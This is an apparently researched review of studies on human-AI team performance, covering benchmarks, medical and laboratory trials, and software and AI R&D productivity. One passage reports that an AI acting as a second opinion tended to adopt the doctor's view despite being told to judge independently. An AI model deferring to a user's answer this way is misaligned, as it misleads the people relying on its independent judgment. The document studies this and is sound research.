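GPT-4o lost part of its advantage because people didn't ask it the question as the benchmark worded it. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right on its own. In only 36% of them, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the person rejected it. In the rest, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had left out something essential.

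The researchers disabled copying and pasting to imitate someone who thinks of a question rather than reading it on a screen. This is reasonable for everyday questions, but it probably makes the team score lower than it would in office work, where people can paste in the whole document.

### Working alongside an agent

Unlike a chatbot that responds only in turn, an agent can keep working while its partner reads or edits. In Shao, Samuel and colleagues' *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a person and an agent share a workspace and can both act or send messages at any time. Together they plan a trip, write the literature review for a research paper, or analyse tables of data. The agent can search for flights or papers, run code and edit the shared document.

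Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need completed 150 sessions with an agent built on GPT-4o, 50 for each of three tasks. They rated each joint result and compared it with one that an autonomous agent had produced from the opening request alone. They preferred the joint result in 86% of the comparisons for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for writing about earlier research.

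Shao and colleagues did not test people working without AI, so these win rates only compare the team with the AI alone and measure neither augmentation nor synergy. The judges had also helped to produce the team's result, which may have biased them towards it. The autonomous agent did not have the preferences that people revealed while working with the AI. Drawing out those preferences is much of the job of planning a holiday, so the team's advantage is partly real, but independent judges would give a better estimate of its size.

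The benchmark also scores the collaboration itself. People rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and an AI model labels which messages direct the work. From those labels the researchers calculate how evenly the two sides share the initiative:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is each partner's share of the messages that take the initiative. An even split gives 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and the score is 0 if one partner takes no initiative. Sessions on travel planning averaged 0.88. Sessions on earlier research averaged 0.63 because people often had to direct the agent step by step. Satisfaction in those sessions was only 3.1 out of 5. An even split isn't always better, since a person may be happy to let the agent lead.

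In a smaller test with professional travel planners and data analysts, 70% preferred a version in which the human and the agent could act at any time to one with strict turns, even though the agent was the same in both. A team's score therefore depends on the interface as well as on the model and its users.

### Separating solo skill from skill with AI

A good team score may come from a good model, an able person, easy questions, or a person who is good at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate these with item response theory, the method for analysing exams that METR's formula adapts. They give each person two abilities: θ (theta) for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with AI. In simplified form, with question difficulty d and the logistic function σ from METR's formula:

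- chance of success alone = σ(θ − d)
- chance of success with AI = σ(κ − d)

For a person with θ = 0 and κ = 1.5, AI raises the chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 from 50% to 82%, a gain of 32 points. On a question of difficulty 4, the chance rises from 2% to 8%, a gain of six points. The person's ability with AI is the same in both cases, so comparing raw gains between people who answered different questions would be misleading. The model can also adjust for one AI having had stronger partners than another.

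Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to 667 people working with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 points and Llama by 23. They call this synergy, but it is augmentation in the terms used here because the comparison is with people working without AI. The most able people still performed best with AI, but the least able gained the most from it.

The evidence that the two abilities differ is fairly strong. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a model with separate abilities predicted the answers better by about five standard errors. People with stronger theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, also tended to do better with the AI, but not alone. They may be better at noticing what the AI hasn't been told. But the study didn't try to change this skill, so it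 can't show that training people in it would make them better partners.

Riedl and Rosas use "synergy" in another sense, for information about the right answer that comes only from the human and the AI together. A team can have this synergy even when it scores lower than the AI alone. Their main evidence is that people improved on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, and so had no correct answer to give them.

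That last step calls for caution, because an AI that fails a question with one standard prompt may still be able to answer it. In *ChatBench*, Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but the team answered correctly. In nearly half of those conversations, the model supplied the right answer after the person asked in their own way. The person still helped by asking well, but a better prompt might have achieved the same without a person.

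### Simulated users

*ChatBench* needed 650 people for about 25 minutes each, or some 270 hours in total, to test two models. Simulating the user with a language model would avoid most of that work for each new system, but the simulated user has to make the same mistakes people make.

Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and told it to act as a human seeking the answer from an AI. They compared its success on each question with real users' success. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line with each other.

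| Way of predicting real users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, no extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without extra training, the simulated user predicted the team's performance less accurately than the AI-alone score did. Its questions were too good, so it overestimated the team's success. Training it on conversations about 237 of the questions improved its predictions for the others, but they were still off by 15 to 17 percentage points on average. For Llama, they were only slightly better than the AI-alone score. The test conversations also came from the same study and the same two models, so it is unknown how well the simulator would work for a new model or a different kind of task.

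In *Collaborative Gym*, by contrast, simulated users made the teams look less successful. Real people made sure their teams finished every task, while the same agent with a simulated partner finished 74% of the travel plans within the 30-step limit. But when the task was writing about earlier research, the automatic quality scores were almost identical, both at 0.66 out of 1.

Counting unfinished tasks can change which system scores higher. Among travel plans completed in simulation, the GPT-4o agent with a partner scored 0.67 and the autonomous agent scored 0.59. But the autonomous agent completed more plans, 87% compared with 74%. If a missing plan counts as zero, the autonomous agent scores higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.49.

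Judges asked which of two sessions had a simulated user were right only 57% of the time, which could be chance. The agents made broadly similar kinds of mistakes with simulated and real users, although communication failures appeared in 80% of simulated sessions and 65% of real ones. Such simulations can help developers find faults in an agent before they pay for human testers. But simulated users who sound human don't necessarily succeed and fail as often as humans do, so the size of augmentation or synergy still has to be measured with real people.

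## Do human–AI teams do better than the human or the AI alone?

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the team does worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before current systems, and most involved non-generative AI, such as programs that classify images.

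In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost none of the same studies. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
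| Results used for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results used for synergy | 370 | 171 |

An augmentation of 0.53 would lift an average person to about the 70th percentile of people working unaided. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because the pattern of results suggests that small studies with large gains are overrepresented. The synergy figure comes from the 9% of results with an AI-alone score, and studies that reported an AI-alone score may differ from the rest. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

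The negative synergy figures are slightly exaggerated, because the higher of two noisy solo scores is too high on average. But in a study with 50 people per group, this bias would account for at most about 0.08 standard deviations, so it can't explain either result.

### The kind of task and the stronger side

In the 2024 review, human–AI teams scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI alone on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, teams scored 0.19 standard deviations above the better of the two. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not. That gain was based on only 34 results, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48, so the evidence does not establish the common claim that people and AI show synergy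 in creative work.

One explanation is that creative work includes routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work into parts in advance. The 2026 review found more augmentation and synergy where people and AI divided the work, though these experiments may have differed in other ways.

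Whether the person or the AI was stronger mattered even more. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better. This is partly because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the team's result started from what the person would have done anyway. If the person is stronger, each piece of good advice they accept can put the team ahead of both, but if the AI is stronger, they have to accept most of its advice just to match it. The synergy in *CentaurEval*, which was designed around tasks the AI could hardly ever do alone, fits this pattern.

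Augmentation shows the opposite pattern, with people gaining more when the AI is better at the task than they are. As models improve, they will be better than people at more tasks, so average synergy could keep falling even while people gain more from using AI.

### Medical advice for the public

A large trial with members of the public shows how much of a model's ability can be lost when people consult it in conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem, written as if about themselves. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were worried about. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally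 use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Somewhat under half | Similar to people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. On this measure, people did worse with a model than with their usual methods.

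Information was lost in both directions between users and models. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, compared with more than 90% when they had the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information, adding more symptoms later in seven of those. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

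The second, larger loss was that about half of the correct suggestions made in conversation never reached the final answer. The models offered 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct. People therefore chose among the suggestions hardly better than if they had picked at random.

The researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, and later models may ask better questions. Participants earned £2.25 and weren't ill, so they had less reason than a worried patient to describe every symptom. But a better medical exam score wouldn't fix either loss, since models scored above 80% on exam questions about some of the same conditions while their users scored below 20%.

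### Trials with doctors

The first well-known trial of doctors using a model found almost no benefit, even though doctors should be better at telling a model what matters and judging its answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, GPT-4 raised the score by two points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible.

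In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 other doctors using the same cases, format and scoring, but replaced free use of the AI with a fixed procedure. Doctors pasted in the whole case, and the AI gave its own assessment and compared it with theirs. Scores rose by seven to ten points.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had prepared from the same case.

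| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In all three trials the AI alone had the highest score, although its lead in the second was small enough to be chance. In the two trials with large gains, the model always received the full case, which it did not when the public or the doctors in the first trial used it. The kidney trial's gain may also look large because its control group had no other resources, while Goh's control group and the public in the British trial could look things up.

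Results also depend on the kind of question. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 doctors in which GPT-4 raised scores on questions about how to treat a patient by 6.5 points and added about two minutes to each case.

Studies based on written cases don't measure patients' health, and better answers may not improve it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a study of 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have three years' training, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without an AI that checked their notes and raised alerts.

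Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Detecting a modest benefit in outcomes this rare might take more than 100,000 patients. The trial makes a large health benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. It didn't test the AI alone, so it can't be used to measure synergy.

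### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. Most earlier studies of harmful uplift in biology had asked people to write plans. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to complete harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

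The main test was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect was positive. People with AI also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers had not planned the combined analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the test they had planned.

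The null result is therefore poor evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But both intervals end well below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a safety concern, so an effect that large is unlikely for beginners like these using these models on these tasks.

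The result can't be extended to people with training, who might spot a model's mistakes, or to a whole weapons project, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. It is also a poor guide to current models. At METR's latest rate, time horizons have doubled about four times since that summer, though performance on software tasks is weak evidence of laboratory skills.

A study of computer-based tasks, using models from the same period, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They estimate that, overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The largest gain on a single test was about fourfold, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Novices with AI still beat experts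 without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

The two studies' results probably differ largely because the work was different. A model can answer a question about a procedure in text. In the laboratory, AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where people could get usable step-by-step instructions. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. For assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

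### Why teams fall short

Suppose a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and either keeps her own or switches. The team's accuracy is then:

T = H + aR − bW

- H is her accuracy alone.
- R is the share of questions where she is wrong and the AI is right.
- W is the share where she is right and the AI is wrong.
- a is how often she switches when switching would help.
- b is how often she switches when it would hurt.

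Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then only the AI is right in 24% of cases (R), and only the person is right in 14% (W). If she always switches to the AI's answer when they disagree, the team scores 80%, the same as the AI alone. If she switches half the time, regardless of who is right, it scores 75%. If she accepts three-quarters of the helpful advice and a quarter of the harmful advice, it scores 84.5%. Synergy therefore depends on her telling good advice from bad, because simply trusting the AI more raises both the share of helpful advice she accepts (a) and the share of harmful advice she accepts (b).

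Qazi, Ali and colleagues (*Trust or Verify?*, 2025) designed a trial to isolate over-reliance, which means accepting bad advice. They let 44 doctors choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or ones with serious mistakes inserted. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it and that the flawed advice significantly lowered diagnostic scores, even though all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

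The kidney trial measured the opposite failure, ignoring good advice. In 178 cases, doctors first gave a wrong answer and then saw a correct suggestion from GPT-5. They corrected themselves in only 85 of these cases, so a was 48%. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, which Bentegeac and colleagues take as a sign that AI rarely did harm. But the 69 appear to include all the answers that were right at first. It isn't clear how often the AI contradicted them, so the trial is much better evidence of under-reliance than of resistance to bad advice.

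Radiologists also gave AI too little weight in a study that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the 227 radiologists on one common measure, but because of this under-reliance, having it did not improve their average accuracy. In Kenya, experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious alerts as mostly or definitely appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%.

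Poor prompting makes the AI's answer worse before anyone has to judge it. The clearest evidence comes from the British trial, which kept the models and medical problems the same and changed only the source of the description. When users described the problem themselves, the share of cases in which the models mentioned a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points. Practice alone may not fix poor prompting. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

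When the person and the AI make the same mistakes, R shrinks and there is less good advice to accept. An AI that sees the person's answer can also pick up the person's mistakes, which makes its second opinion less useful. Everett and colleagues randomly varied whether the AI assessed a case before or after the doctor. When the AI went second, it received the doctor's answer with the case and was told to analyse the case independently first. Transcripts suggested that it followed the doctor's view anyway. Doctors whose AI went first scored nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those whose AI went second. The AI's loss of independence may explain only part of this difference, because the order also changes how doctors think and work.

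Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows how much a team's performance depends on knowing when to defer to the AI. The experiment used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate on each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Best possible if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
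| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the score a team would get if it always followed whichever member was right. Both teams could have beaten their better member by about 15 points, but the bird team beat its better member by nine and the hotel team scored four points below its own. People judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and they had no way of knowing when to keep their own answer over the AI's. People who could identify birds could also tell when the AI had misidentified one.

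Feedback may teach people when to defer to the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found positive synergy where people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on whether answers were right. Explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy. This might be why explanations made no overall difference in the original review, but the reanalysis compares different experiments, so it can't establish the cause.

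Another option is to stop leaving it to the person to decide when to rely on the AI. Rajpurkar proposed that AI should read the scans it is confident about and doctors should read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This would avoid much of the loss that occurs when doctors ignore the AI's advice. But no doctor would see the scans on which the AI is confident and wrong, so the safety of this approach depends on how rare those scans are.

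## How much does AI speed up software developers and research organisations?

In a randomised trial at METR in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down on their own projects, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Newer tools probably save time, but measuring how much has become harder, partly because many programmers no longer want to work without them.

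### A trial with experienced developers

The 16 developers in the trial were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks before learning which ones would allow AI, they couldn't pick easier ones for either condition. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

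They completed 246 tasks, 136 with permission to use AI and 110 without, which took about two hours each. The researchers measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Developers took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw times showed a 34% slowdown, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for this.

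The table shows what each forecast or estimate implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6 both with and without AI. But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task took with AI and without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

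Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

Lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down by a similar amount to the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The researchers found more support for explanations based on the work itself. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. This fits the large gap in speed between maintainers and contractors on METR's own code, because an assistant is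 less useful to someone who already knows the code well.

The result applies to experts using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects. Becker and colleagues thought AI might still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to help even experts. The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is also uncertain.

### When developers won't work without AI

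METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI now seemed to save time, but that the estimates were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

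Both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. When METR (2026) surveyed those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

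Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 1.9 hours each and the other four to half an hour each, reducing her total from 20 hours to 13.4, a saving of 33%. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

A reanalysis of the data supports this concern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Developers could partly predict where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld would probably have shown larger gains too.

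Working time had also become harder to define. If an agent spends an hour on a repair while its user writes documentation, the repair might count as an hour of her time or as the five minutes she spent giving instructions.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the data suggest that newer models materially speed developers up. This claim is stronger than the intervals support, but the direction of the bias and METR's conversations with developers make it plausible.

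METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants all tried to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, with eight hours of active human time. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a better model, so it can't be compared with the earlier results, which compare AI with no AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear score, and agents tend to do well on such tasks.

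### From one developer to a company

A company's output depends on how its staff choose projects, pass work to each other and check the results, so making each person faster at one task may change total output very little. Companies also rarely give out AI tools at random, which means researchers usually have to infer their effect from records of output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the main code.

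Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used AI more.

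The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, found average rises of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods miss a gain that grows with use. But productive developers may also use AI more because they have more work to do. The models also improved over the same months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice. When they tested for a jump after an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found one as large as those after real releases.

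The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers apparently did not respond to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. However, more code isn't necessarily more useful work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but they wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, so a study that counted lines of code would have recorded a gain.

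The company's results also help explain why other studies disagree. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a change too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial used old, complicated projects and was much shorter. But this company set no limit on spending on AI tools and strongly encouraged their use, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

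### Review and other bottlenecks

By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

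The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly. But this measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain later. Management's count of merged pull requests also did not show that people were checking less of the code.

Human review doesn't always decline this much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as before coding agents became common. For pull requests with detectable AI use, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive contributors caused most of it.

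Review can limit how much AI speeds up a team. Suppose a team's programmers write 20 changes a week and its reviewers can check 24. If AI doubles the programmers' output to 40, the team can release only 24 changes a week, an increase of 20%, and the review queue grows by 16 every week. To release more, the team has to add reviewers, make reviewing faster or check less carefully.

In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity far more than software releases. This could be because review, testing or deciding what to build had become the bottleneck, or because much of the extra code was of little value.

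When the steps follow one another, a standard formula gives the overall speed-up:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster, the whole job gets only 1.85 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

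Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A commenter discussing the figure under a post by Kwa pointed out that if engineers had been spending half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, their code output could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work also got faster, or that much of the new code needed less of it.

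### METR's assessment at Anthropic

An AI company's most important output is better models, so METR's 11-week study at Anthropic measured the models' progress on a capability index instead of how fast the staff worked.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the report at length, the researchers saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

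In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, but that AI companies give it free access to models.

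METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

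The comparison has other weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easy-to-check tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Both could exaggerate the acceleration. The scale is also partly arbitrary, as Lewis argued about capability measures in general, so gaining points twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is doing twice as much research.

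METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without it would be 1.2 units a year. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that it had made few fully autonomous contributions so far, so most of the gain came from people and AI working together.

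### Could higher spending explain it?

Anthropic may have progressed faster simply because it spent more. If a laboratory's progress doubles when it doubles its spending, each dollar buys as much progress as before, and AI need not have made anyone more productive.

METR thinks faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, experiments, data and AI agents. METR saw figures for some of these, but Anthropic removed so much of the evidence that outsiders can't work out how much each contributed.

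Spending on agents makes the question harder, because it fits both explanations. A company that pays for a million hours of agents' work is spending more and also using AI to do research. The distinction may not matter much for predicting how quickly models will improve, but it matters more for predicting whether the acceleration can continue, since a company can't keep raising its spending at the same rate forever.

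### Why METR gave staff polls little weight

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. That was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

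As in the bottleneck example, a researcher might honestly report a twelvefold gain on half the job while the whole job becomes less than twice as fast. Experiments also still take time to run, and a researcher with 12 times as many ideas may not have the computing power to test them all.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much even a smaller claim would imply. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

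METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, considering the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing problematic. It also pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate AI's effects. These objections don't imply that AI was having little effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

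### Comparing the evidence

Self-reports are inexpensive and quick to collect, but they can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gain in value may be smaller because AI helps most with less important work, or because it leads people to take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way then, found that AI slowed developers down, although the survey respondents and the trial's developers did different work.

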